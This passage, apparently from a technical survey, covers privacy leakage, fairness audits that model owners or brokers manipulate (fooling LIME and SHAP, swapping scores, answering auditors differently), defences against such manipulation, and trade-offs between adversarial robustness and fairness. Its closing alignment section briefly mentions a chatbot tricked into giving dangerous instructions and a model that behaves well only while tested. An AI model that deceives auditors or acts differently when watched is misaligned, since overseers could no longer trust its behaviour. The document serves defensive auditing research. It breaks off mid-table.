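The fairer model leaked less on its own, which Tian and colleagues attribute mainly to its lower confidence on most training pictures. But an attacker who recorded scores from both versions of the model could learn more than from either alone. An outsider might get both sets of scores by querying a service before and after an update, and might even prompt the update by reporting the bias. The attacks that infer a person's sex would matter mainly to someone who sees the model's output but not the photograph.

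The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tian and colleagues report averages, and nine-tenths of the training pictures came from one sex, so leakage could have risen for the minority without showing in the averages. The effect also depends on the type of model. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods and found no consistent effect on leakage. The method Chang and Shokri used generally reduced leakage most in random forests, but performed poorly on neural networks and on single decision trees, the type they had studied. An owner therefore can't predict how a fairness method will affect privacy and has to measure it, as with robustness.

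Equal error rates across groups don't ensure equal protection from attribute inference either. On the Census data, the attack's accuracy differed by 12.5 points between men and women, and an equalized odds constraint reduced the gap only to 11.5 points. Kabir and colleagues cut it to 2.1 points by resampling the training data so that marital status was equally correlated with income for both sexes. The resampling left out a third of the training records but hardly changed the model's accuracy. With 51 groups instead of two, the gap fell only from 22.9 to 10.9 points.

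### Measuring leakage by group

The owner knows which records were in the training data, so they can run the attacks themselves. For each combination of group and label, they should take training records and similar records that were not used in training. They then set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags only a small share of the records not used in training, such as 0.1 per cent, and count how many training records it correctly flags.

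An attack's average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk because most people an attacker asks about were never in the data. Suppose 1,000 members are mixed with 100,000 outsiders. At the rates in the smile study, the attack on the original model would correctly identify 6 members and wrongly flag 100 outsiders. This supports *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025), which argues that the literature may have overstated the risk of membership inference. It cites a review in which no attack was both reliable and computationally practical against an accurate model that wasn't overfitted. But a low average doesn't rule out a serious leak in one small subgroup, so the model's owner still has to check for one.

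Small cells make this difficult, because a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent among 200 unseen records is less than one record. The owner can accept a rate of 1 per cent for such cells, or retrain the model many times on random halves of the data, so that each record is in the training set for only some of the runs.

The owner should set a separate threshold for each cell, using different records from those used to score the attack. In Chang and Shokri's experiment with synthetic data, separate thresholds raised the attack's accuracy on the smallest cell from 52.9 to 61.8 per cent. But that cell had only about 25 training records. Even if the model leaked nothing, a threshold chosen to best separate 25 members from 25 non-members would score about 58 per cent on average on those same records, so much of the increase could be an artefact. The law school results are more reliable because their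 smallest cells had about 200 training records, so chance would add only about 3 points.

*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) shows that different attacks expose different members, so testing a model with one attack isn't enough. A low attack score also doesn't prove that the model is safe. According to *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025), an attack's success can depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the population, and standard tests may not use all of that knowledge.

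If a cell leaks too much, the owner can use differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any one record. In Suleymanov and colleagues' tests, this reduced leakage to near the level of guessing in most cells, but its effect on accuracy varied widely between cells. On bank marketing data, a random forest's accuracy fell by 35 and 40 points in the two cells with the favourable label, and rose by 2 and 4 points in the others. The favourable cells make up only about an eighth of the data, so overall accuracy would fall by roughly 3 points. The owner should therefore check accuracy in every cell before accepting the private model.

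### Measuring output shifts

To find out whether a classifier's outputs carry group information, the owner can apply the same changes to matched inputs from each group and compare how far each group's scores move. For photographs, these could be fixed changes in brightness, colour, compression and shape. Cerreta and Costa suggested this kind of test but did not try it.

When the two groups are equally large, an attacker who guesses the group from the flag has an accuracy of 50 per cent plus half the difference in flag rates. For example, if a change makes the model flag 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other, the attacker will be right 70 per cent of the time. Standard changes may miss the best overlay, so a small difference doesn't prove the model is safe. The owner can also run an automatic search like BADAAS for a limited number of rounds.

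Slightly altering every incoming picture is unlikely to stop the attack. When Cerreta and Costa shifted, blurred, recompressed or brightened the pictures after adding the overlay, the attack's accuracy fell by at most 2.1 points.

### Setting query limits

A query limit protects against a long search but not against a few well-chosen queries. At 1,000 queries a day per account, a search that needs 26 million queries would take one account about 70 years, but 1,000 accounts could finish it in less than a month. The owner should therefore test whether the limit also catches many accounts sending near-identical images. Neither control helps if the attacker can download the model, search privately and use the finished overlay on the live service.

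Attribute inference needs far fewer queries. To guess whether someone is married, the attacker submits two versions of that person's record that differ only in marital status. Hiding confidence scores doesn't fully prevent this. Kabir and colleagues got similar results with an attack that needs only the predicted labels. The model's owner can still look for pairs of queries that differ only in a sensitive attribute, and consider whether the model needs that attribute as an input.

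## Auditing fairness when the results may be manipulated

In a fairness audit, someone other than the model's owner tests how the model treats different groups. The owner may want to pass without fixing the model. A broker or reporting service that handles the model's outputs could also alter them before they reach the auditor. The audit's threat model should therefore treat both the owner and these intermediaries as possible adversaries.

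An audit that wrongly finds a system fair leaves every other weakness in place. If an auditor wrongly tells the grant agency from the first section that its error rates are equal, the agency has no reason to fix the false positives in language B, and fraudsters can keep collecting there. The agency may also put off its next test.

### Early ways to fake an explanation

LIME and SHAP are popular tools for estimating how much each feature of a record, such as age or race, contributed to a model's decision. They make many altered copies of the record, run the model on them and measure how its output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that the copies often look unlike any real record. They trained a detector to recognise the copies, then built a system that used a biased model on real records and a harmless one on the copies.

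On the COMPAS reoffending data, the biased model labelled every African American defendant high risk and nobody else. After the attack, LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up feature first for every test record. SHAP was harder to fool. Race was no longer its top-ranked feature for 84 per cent of records when the harmless model used one made-up feature, and for 67 per cent when it used two. The version built to fool LIME still gave every real defendant the same label as before, so counting its decisions by race would have exposed the bias.

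Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) show in *Fairwashing* how a dishonest owner can fake a model's explanation without changing the model. Their software searches for short lists of if-then rules that usually agree with the model but treat groups more equally, and the owner can present one of these lists as a summary of the model. On the Adult census data, the chosen list agreed with the model for 90.8 per cent of people and had a demographic parity difference of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the model.

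The list and the model would have identical gaps if they agreed about everyone, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the 9.2 per cent of people on whom they differ. An auditor should ask for those cases broken down by group. Explanations of single decisions are even weaker evidence. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 rejected women and, for each one, found a rule list that gave the same decision as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

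### Giving people each other's scores

An attack published in June 2026 reassigns scores among people without changing the model. Suppose a model approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Two people in group A score 0.9 and 0.6, and two in group B score 0.4 and 0.2, so the model approves all of group A and none of group B. If an attacker swaps the 0.6 and the 0.4, each group has one approval, so their approval rates are equal. The full list of scores is unchanged, so checking its average or spread would not reveal the swap.

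Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, call this targeted identity re-association. In the simpler of their two versions, the attacker sorts people by score and works down the list. Wherever a member of one chosen group is directly above a member of the other, the attacker swaps the two with a set probability, then repeats the pass several times. The attacker needs the scores and each person's group, but no access to the model's internals or training data. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) had already warned that a model distributor or broker could carry out such attacks without training anything.

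The table shows the results for ten passes with a swap probability of 0.25. Zero is ideal, and the sign shows the direction of the gap. The odds measure averages the gaps in true and false positive rates instead of taking the larger one.

| Data and model | Demographic parity, before | After | Average odds, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
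| Diabetes, neural network | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| German credit, neural network | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

The gap in demographic parity almost vanishes only in the first row, where the attack also created a large gap in error rates. An auditor who checked both measures would have noticed. On the German credit dataset, stronger settings brought the logistic regression gap close to zero, but most settings made the neural network look less fair, probably because the published algorithm always moves the same group down the list. This widens the gap if that group already has the lower approval rate.

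Khan and Khan also report that SHAP's attribution to sex fell to almost zero, but they show this only for the diabetes data. The evidence comes from benchmarks, with test sets of about 104 and 200 people.

The harm depends on where the swap happens. If it affects only the auditor's copy, patients still get their original scores and the real gap remains. If a broker passes the swapped scores on to a clinic, some patients get another person's diabetes score.

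### Answering the auditor differently

A model owner who recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from other users' queries. Something similar has reportedly happened outside fairness auditing. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found (cited in Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*).

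A system's owner may need to alter very few answers to pass a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor tests 200 people from each of two groups and finds a gap between their rates that is one percentage point above the limit. Each altered answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the owner can pass by altering two of the 400 answers. In general, the owner must alter at least (gap − limit) × (size of the smaller group) answers.

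The auditor can include check queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, for instance from using an ordinary customer account. If 50 of the 400 queries are checks and the owner can recognise a fifth of them, the chance of catching at least one of the two changes is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵⁰, or about 18 per cent.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, tested whether private labelled data could expose such an owner. Their auditor flags an owner whose answers contain more errors than a good model should make. To simulate manipulation, they applied standard methods for repairing unfairness only to the audit queries, and found that an owner could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the audit grew to 5,000 records, the gap an owner could hide without being flagged fell to zero in the smile-detection test, but not in the other three.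 Altered answers stand out more in smile detection because good models rarely get smiles wrong.

They also proved that this defence fails if the owner knows the auditor's reference data and standard. The owner can then pick answers that look both fair and plausible, if any exist.

An owner who answers an audit honestly can still switch models afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Padala and Gujar, 2026) calculates how unfair the new model could be if it repeated every audited answer. In an invented example, a model approves 300 of the 500 people in one group and 250 of the 500 in another, a gap of 0.10. The owner can widen the gap by approving the 200 people refused in the first group and refusing the 250 approved in the second. An auditor who can check 100 people does best to choose them all from these 450, but the owner can still change the other 350 answers, raising the gap by 350/500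 to 0.80. This is a worst case because it assumes that the owner can change any unaudited answer at will. The trained models in the study could not deviate as far.

### Active auditing of several groups

In active auditing, the auditor uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) presents a method that does this for several groups at once.

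Each query contains one person from every group, and the owner reveals only the differences between their outcomes. If the model approves the first and third of three people and refuses the second, the owner reveals 1 for the first minus the second, 0 for the first minus the third, and −1 for the second minus the third. For each pair of groups, the average difference over random queries equals the gap between their approval rates, however the auditor combines people into queries.

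The auditor starts with a collection of candidate rules, called bias probes, that predict these differences. The auditor draws queries at random, submits each one only if the remaining candidates disagree about the answer, and then discards the candidates that predicted it wrongly. If the owner is honest and the true rule is among the candidates, then with high probability the rule the auditor ends up with is wrong on at most a small share ε of queries. Each predicted difference is off by at most 2, so the rule's average is within 2ε of the true gap. A richer collection of candidates requires more queries.

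Ajarra and Basu then allow the owner to watch the auditor's running estimate and falsify answers strategically. The auditor replaces each query with many close variants and takes the most common answer. This works under two assumptions. Whatever has happened before, the owner falsifies each answer with probability at most p, which is below one half. And a random variant has a different true answer from the original with probability at most ρ. The chance that a variant gives the wrong answer is then at most β = p + ρ − pρ, and the number of variants needed for each query is

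R = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (1 − 2β)², rounded up,

where N is the number of queries an honest owner would require and δ is the accepted chance that the audit fails. The table uses N = 100 and δ = 0.05.

| False answers, p | Variants that differ, ρ | β | Variants per query | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 33 | 3,300 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.335 | 153 | 15,300 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 847 | 84,700 |
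| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.52 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The last row matters because the paper assumes β is below one half whenever p is, which isn't always true. An auditor has to consider both probabilities together.

In a test on COMPAS with p = 0.40, the error in the estimated gap, averaged over five runs, rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. It rose from 0 to 0.074 for an auditor who tried to reconstruct the whole model instead.

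The guarantee covers an owner who lies some of the time, but an owner who recognises the auditor and switches to a fairer model will give the same false answer to every variant, so the majority vote will also be false. The queries are easy to recognise, because ordinary customers don't submit one person from each group and ask for differences. An auditor can submit the people separately and calculate the differences, but then learns the individual decisions that the method was designed to keep confidential.

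### An audit procedure

No single precaution stops all of these manipulations, so an auditor needs several.

| Step | Manipulation it counters | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the data and measures beforehand | A flattering sample, measure or summary of the model | Altered answers |
| Hide audit queries among normal traffic | Special answers for the auditor | Bias in cases the queries don't cover |
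| Repeat queries with close variants | Occasional false answers | The same false answer to every variant |
| Compare the audited model with the deployed one | A switch after the audit | Changes after the last comparison |
| Keep raw outputs | Swapped scores and edited reports | Answers altered before the auditor receives them |

Before the first query, the auditor should write down which groups to compare, which measures to use, what gaps are acceptable and which people to test. The test should include enough people from small groups to detect a serious gap, and the measures should cover both approval rates and error rates. The auditor can keep this plan from the system's owner but publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that can later be used to prove nobody changed the plan.

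The owner of a model shouldn't choose the sample used to audit it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines ways to alter an audit dataset so that it seems to meet a fairness standard, and statistical tests for detecting the alteration. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) shows that a biased choice of the records SHAP uses for comparison can make a sensitive feature look less important without any change to the model.

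The auditor should hide the queries by sending realistic records one at a time through ordinary accounts, where the law allows it. Realistic records also weaken attacks like that of Slack and colleagues, which depend on detecting artificial records.

If the model's owner has to cooperate, the auditor can hide the audit sample inside a larger set of queries. In Godinot and colleagues' protocol, the owner answers every query in the larger set and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a random sample of them, using a cryptographic method that hides from the owner which answers were chosen. For the gap between racial groups in the COMPAS dataset, with 50 check queries and an owner trying to hide half the gap, they calculated a 90 per cent chance of detection, against 68 per cent if the auditor didn't hide the sample. For language groups in a hate speech dataset, the chance was 2.8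 per cent, because the gap was tiny and the smallest group made up 8 per cent of the data.

The 90 per cent figure assumes that a very cautious owner changes 156 answers to remove the whole gap from the larger set. By a normal approximation, an owner who accepted a one in five risk of failing could change about 95, and the chance of detection would be about 75 per cent.

Before seeing any answers, the auditor should choose variants that differ only in details that ought not to matter. The auditor should submit them from different accounts, because an owner who blocks near-identical queries to stop attackers would notice an auditor too. The auditor should also resubmit some people's records in different batches, because an attacker who swaps scores within a batch may give the same person a different score each time.

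Repeating the old queries won't reveal a switch by a careful owner, who will have kept those answers unchanged. Under the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, the owner has also committed to answers that the auditor has not yet examined. The auditor can later retrieve a random sample of these and compare them with the answers ordinary accounts receive. If the deployed model answers 5 per cent of inputs differently, 60 comparisons have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one difference. The owner should keep a record of model updates, because a legitimate update also changes some answers.

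For every query, the auditor should store the input, the exact output, the time and the account. The auditor should then calculate the fairness measures from these records instead of accepting a summary. If a broker delivers the outputs, the owner's system can digitally sign each score together with the person's record, so that the broker can't assign the score to someone else without being detected. The signature doesn't help if the owner is cheating.

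Stored results can also expose a dishonest auditor. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), several auditors share their measurements of a language model, and a single dishonest auditor can make the model appear fair. Each false report looks like an honest one from an auditor with unusual queries. But the dishonest auditor has to adjust its reports every round to keep cancelling out the others' results, so its new reports stop resembling its earlier ones.

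## Repairing unfairness and weak robustness together

If an owner's tests reveal both an error gap and a robustness gap, fixing one on its own can worsen the other. Adversarial training, a standard defence against altered inputs, can widen gaps between groups, and a fairness constraint can make a model easier to attack. Both effects depend on where training puts the decision boundary.

### How adversarial training widens gaps

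Adversarial training looks for the model f that minimises the average, over the training inputs, of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

where x is an input, y is its correct label and δ is a change no larger than ε. In practice, the software attacks each batch of training inputs using the current model, trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels, and moves on to the next batch. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that increase the loss and pulls the input back whenever the total change exceeds ε.

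*To be Robust or to be Fair* measured how this affects individual classes of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

Under attack, the ordinary model got every picture in these classes wrong. Adversarial training therefore helped every class, but it helped cats least and lowered their accuracy on unaltered pictures the most. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in each class, so a shortage of cat pictures can't explain the difference.

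Another kind of defence has produced gaps between groups of people rather than classes of objects. It rejects inputs that look unlike the training data, on the theory that attacks usually do. Richards and Matuszek (2023), in *Machine Learning Security as a Source of Unfairness in Human-Robot Interaction*, added this defence to a network that recognises single spoken words, then tested it only on honest speakers. The rate of wrongful rejections differed by age, gender and, most of all, accent.

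### How a fairness constraint can weaken robustness

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that fairness and robustness pull the decision boundary in opposite directions. Their proof uses much the same simplified setting as *To be Robust or to be Fair*. A linear model predicts which of two equally common groups an example belongs to. Both groups have normally distributed values, but one is more spread out than the other.

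In this invented example, the compact group's values have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out group's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The model assigns everyone above a cut-off to the spread-out group. An attacker can shift any value by 0.5.

| Training goal | Cut-off | Errors, compact group | Errors, spread-out group | Under attack, compact | Under attack, spread-out |
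|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Equal errors | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.2% | 13.9% |
| Fewest errors under attack | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 7.8% | 21.5% |

Giving both groups the same error rate requires a cut-off the same number of standard deviations from both means, here 1.33. This moves the cut-off towards the compact group, whose members are close together, so a small shift carries more of them across it. The average error under attack rises from 15.1 to 17.1 per cent. Adversarial training moves the cut-off the other way and leaves the spread-out group with more errors.

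In this example, the group that the ordinary model served best becomes easier to attack, while the other group becomes harder to attack. The conflict disappears if both groups are equally spread out, because all three cut-offs then fall halfway between the means. The proof by Tran and colleagues covers equal overall error rates, not demographic parity or equalized odds, and it limits how different the spreads can be for a given size of attack.

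Their experiments on neural networks gave the same result. As they strengthened the fairness penalty on a face dataset, the share of correct answers that an attack could flip grew by up to 9 per cent. They also reported a sharp fall in the average distance to the boundary, but they estimated distance from the difference between the model's two highest class probabilities, which actually measures confidence. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) both repeat the claim about distance but cite this study for it, so they add no independent evidence.

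Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, were more optimistic about repairing both problems together. Small alterations to celebrity photographs widened a model's gap in true positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. An attack on fairness raises scores in the group that already has higher ones and lowers them in the other. An attack on accuracy would also lower the score of a qualified member of the lower-scoring group, so for these people, training against one attack protects against both. For a qualified member of the higher-scoring group, the fairness attack raises the score while the accuracy attack lowers it, so the proof for this case relies on the model being smooth and on similar people existing in the other group.

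This doesn't contradict Tran and colleagues, because Chai and Wang studied how much an attack can change a gap, and even a large gap can stay steady under attack.

Adversarial training may help a small group in some conditions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examined models that learn a misleading clue, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them, and then fail on the few photographed on land. If the clue was only moderately reliable in the training data, training on altered inputs often reduced the model's dependence on it. If the clue was almost always right, this happened only when the proper feature was easy to learn. The tests used synthetic data, so the owner of a real model can't assume either outcome.

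### Adversarial training with a limit on disparity

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* reported an attempt to control both problems at once on the Adult data, using 45,222 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were logistic regression and a small neural network, each trained three times on different splits of the data. Neither used a person's sex to make predictions.

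The attacker could change six numeric fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each, and tried to cause errors rather than disparity. During adversarial training, the researchers also imposed the limit

(average predicted probability for men − average for women)² ≤ τ

on the attacked training data. The main results use τ = 0.015, which allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. The limit applies to probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee any particular demographic parity difference once the model turns them into yes-or-no predictions.

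Balanced accuracy in the next table is the average, in per cent, of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners. The last column is the men's true positive rate minus the women's, on unaltered records. Both gaps are in percentage points.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Under attack | Demographic parity difference, clean | Under attack | True positive gap |
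|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5 | 64.1 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0 | 71.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Logistic, adversarial with limit | 69.1 | 67.3 | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3 | 62.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Network, adversarial with limit | 74.3 | 71.1 | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

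The attack widened the ordinary models' demographic parity difference by 4.9 and 5.6 points. Adversarial training removed 85.7 per cent of that growth for logistic regression and 89.5 per cent for the network. But the total gap under attack fell by only about a fifth, because most of the disparity was there before the attack.

Adding the limit cut the gap under attack by a further 52.2 and 49.2 per cent. It also lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 and 3.1 points compared with adversarial training alone, though both models still did better under attack than the ordinary ones. An owner who faces no attacker would lose more accuracy, because on unaltered records adversarial training and the limit together lowered it by 7.3 points for logistic regression and 4.0 for the network.

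### Why the true positive gap reversed

The limit also changed which sex had the higher true positive rate. Write π for the share of a group that really has a high income, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The share of the group that the model labels as high earners is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Subtracting the women's share (w) from the men's (m) and rearranging gives

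demographic parity difference = πₘ(TPRₘ − TPR_w) + (1 − πₘ)(FPRₘ − FPR_w) + (πₘ − π_w)(TPR_w − FPR_w)

The last term comes from the difference in actual incomes. It is positive whenever more men than women have high incomes and the model is better than guessing for women. If training pushes the total towards zero, at least one of the other terms has to shrink and may turn negative.

Suppose 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have high incomes, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both groups (invented figures). The error rates are equal, but the demographic parity difference is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Removing that difference by changing only the men's true positive rate would require lowering it to about 0.27.

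The gap between men's and women's true positive rates reverses when the women's rate gains on the men's by more than the original gap. In the study, the women's rate gained 20.3 points on the men's with logistic regression, where the original gap was 17.3 points, and 17.4 points with the network, where it was 8.7. Most of this gain came from recognising fewer high-earning men. The men's rate fell by 15.8 points with logistic regression and 11.2 with the network, while the women's rose by 4.5 and 6.2. If a positive prediction meant a loan, the lender would have closed the gap mainly by refusing more high-earning men.

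The logistic model's final gap of −3.0 points is smaller than the variation between its three runs, so the true gap might be zero. With the strictest limit tested, τ = 0.005, the gap under attack reversed much further, to −19.9 points for logistic regression and −22.5 for the network. Logistic regression's balanced accuracy also fell to 59.0 per cent, lower than the ordinary model's under the same attack.

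This is a small benchmark study of one dataset and one protected attribute. The test attack started from only one random point per record, so a stronger attack might do more damage. The researchers also didn't test the limit without adversarial training, so the results don't show whether the limit alone would have caused the reversal.

### What no training method can guarantee

All these repairs assume that the training data are sound. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) asked how fair a model can be if an attacker controls part of the data. In their threat model, each record is selected at random with probability α, and the attacker can replace the selected records with anything. The attacker knows the training method, the true population and all the other records.

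They proved that for any training method there is some learning problem in which, with probability at least one half, the model is as accurate as possible but its demographic parity difference exceeds that of an equally accurate alternative by at least

α / 2P

where P is the smaller group's share of the population and the difference can't exceed 1. With 1 per cent of the records corrupted, the excess is 1 percentage point if the groups are equal in size, 10 points if the smaller group is 5 per cent of the population and 50 points if it is 1 per cent. A similar result holds for true positive rates, with P as the share of people who belong to the group and deserve the favourable outcome.

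The proof uses two populations that differ only in a few rare cases. The attacker adds records so that both populations produce the same mixture of training data. The fairest model is different for each population, but the owner can't tell which population the data came from, however many records they collect. Any model they choose will therefore be wrong for one of the populations.

The theorem shows that bad cases exist, not that every dataset is one. It also assumes the owner must choose from a fixed set of models, and its proof uses a set picked to make the problem hard. Konstantinov and Lampert showed that two natural training methods come within a constant factor of the limits given plenty of data.

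*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can do less damage to accuracy if the model may make some decisions at random. For example, if poisoned records make one group's approval rate look too high, the model can refuse a few of its members by lottery, without identifying the false records. The table shows how much accuracy an attacker can still force the owner to give up, ignoring constant factors.

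| Fairness requirement | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | α |
| Equal true positive rates | √α |
| Equalized odds, or lowest possible error in the worst group | Does not shrink as α shrinks |

For α = 1 per cent, √α is 10 per cent. True positive rates are harder to correct because they are often close to 100 per cent. If an attacker uses a few records to raise one group's apparent rate from 95 to 100 per cent, random refusals barely help, and the easiest way to match the two groups' rates may be to approve nearly everyone in the other group.

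These results protect accuracy more than fairness. Blum and colleagues require the model to satisfy the fairness constraint on the corrupted data, and it may behave differently on real people. Their bound allows corruption of 1 per cent of the data to shift the measured approval rate of a group making up 5 per cent of the population by up to 17 points.

Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that random decisions also halve the lowest error rate achievable against this kind of attacker without a fairness constraint. With a tenth of the data corrupted, the rate falls from 11.1 to 5.6 per cent. The best methods can be built from a multiaccurate model, roughly one whose predictions are right on average within each of many subgroups. Multiaccuracy was first studied for fairness, but in theory it can also make a model more robust.

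### Choosing a repair

Five repairs are worth comparing. The owner should run every retest on trusted records that they did not use to choose the repair. They should also attack the repaired model with newly altered inputs, since those prepared for the old model may fail on the new one merely because it is different.

| Repair | When it suits | Retest that shows success |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the weak group | Both kinds of error are high in that group | Both error rates fall on newly collected records |
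| Group-specific thresholds | One kind of error is too high and the other has room to rise | The harmful error meets its target and the other stays within its limit, with and without an attack |
| Worst-group training | The owner knows the groups and trusts the training labels | The highest group error rate falls, with and without an attack |
| Joint constraints | Attackers can alter inputs and the original gap is also too large | Every group's true and false positive rates are acceptable over several training runs, with and without an attack |
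| Withdrawal from the use | No repair passes, or a group is too small to test | The replacement makes fewer harmful errors for the same group |

Collecting more data is usually the best first step, because it can reduce false positives and false negatives together. It can also dilute poisoning. In the earlier cell with 50 genuine records and 100 poisoned ones, adding 450 genuine records would cut the attacker's share from 67 to 17 per cent. The new records have to come from a trusted source, since a larger dataset with the same share of poison is no safer. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, no method can reliably avoid unequal performance with a finite sample, even a clean one, because small groups supply few examples. The cats in CIFAR-10 also show that classes with equal numbers of examples can differ in robustness.

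Changing a threshold is quick and needs no retraining, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. In the grant example from the first section, the model approves more fraudulent claims in language B and also refuses more honest ones. A stricter threshold for language B would stop some of the fraud but turn away more honest claimants. No threshold can fix both problems, so the agency needs a better model. Separate thresholds also require the system to know each person's group, which may be unlawful to use. If applicants can choose their group on a form, they will choose the one with the easier threshold.

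Worst-group training concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss at the time. Its main advantage is that making the best-served group worse does not improve the training objective, which discourages the levelling down seen in the Adult study. But Tran and colleagues found that it, too, reduced their measure of distance to the decision boundary. It also gives an attacker a reason to poison the smallest group, whose records gain influence over the whole model. Trivedi and colleagues make the same point about fairness rules in federated learning, which they call an attack surface in their own right.

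An owner can avoid part of the conflict by training on the worst group's errors under attack. In the example with two conflicting cut-offs, this puts the cut-off at −0.5. Both groups then have an error rate of 15.9 per cent under attack, and the gap on unaltered values shrinks from 7.3 points to 3.9. The average error under attack is slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the worst-off group does better with and without an attack.

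Joint constraints let the owner state fairness and robustness goals directly. *To be Robust or to be Fair* proposed limiting how far each class's errors may exceed the average. It set separate limits for errors on unaltered inputs and for correct answers that an attack can flip. Related methods have had mixed results on object classes. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), which adjusts the strength of the attack for each class, reports gains of 5 to 10 per cent in the worst class's accuracy over other methods. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* found that giving weak classes more weight lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

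Among studies using data about people, the Adult study is the best evidence for a joint constraint. It also shows why the retest must cover more measures than the one in the constraint. An owner should also first screen the smallest cells for poisoning, because a strict fairness constraint made poisoned models less fair in experiments by Chang and colleagues. When the groups are output classes, the owner can use the score developed by Shah and colleagues to compare successive versions of a model without running an attack on each.

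Withdrawal is the right choice if a missed attack would do serious harm and the owner can't collect enough trusted records to test a repair. It can be temporary or partial. The grant agency could have staff review claims in language B instead of paying them automatically while it collects better data. If those reviews take weeks, honest speakers of language B will wait longer than everyone else, so the agency should either add enough staff to avoid the delay or review a similar share of claims in both languages. It should also measure the reviewers' errors in each language, because people can be biased and fraudsters will test the new process too.

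## Whether one adversarial framing can unite fairness and alignment work

A developer who trains on the worst group's errors under attack treats unfairness and weak robustness as one problem. The developer imagines an opponent who picks the group and alters the inputs, and prepares for the worst result. This approach might extend to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend even when they become very capable. Alignment researchers also worry about worst cases, such as a chatbot tricked into giving dangerous instructions, or a model that behaves well only while its developers test it.

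However, researchers disagree about what alignment means. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two communities. AI safety researchers mostly treat alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and start by asking whose values and interests a system's objective represents.

### One formula for three defences

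At its strongest, the proposal is that a system should behave acceptably for the worst group, input and data change that an opponent could choose. Write T for the training method, D′ for the training data after the opponent has changed it, and T(D′) for the model that results. The developer's problem is

min over T, max over g ∈ G and D′ ∈ U, of the average over people in g of [ max over δ ∈ Δ of loss(T(D′)(x + δ), y) ]

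where x is a person's input, y is the correct answer and δ is the opponent's change to the input. G is the list of groups, Δ the set of allowed input changes and U the set of datasets the opponent could produce. The developer commits to T first, and the opponent responds knowing it.

Limiting what the opponent controls gives three familiar defences.

| The opponent controls | Groups G | Input changes Δ | Datasets U | Result |
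|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | Every listed group | None | The real data only | Worst-group training |
| The input | Everyone as one group | Up to size ε | The real data only | Adversarial training |
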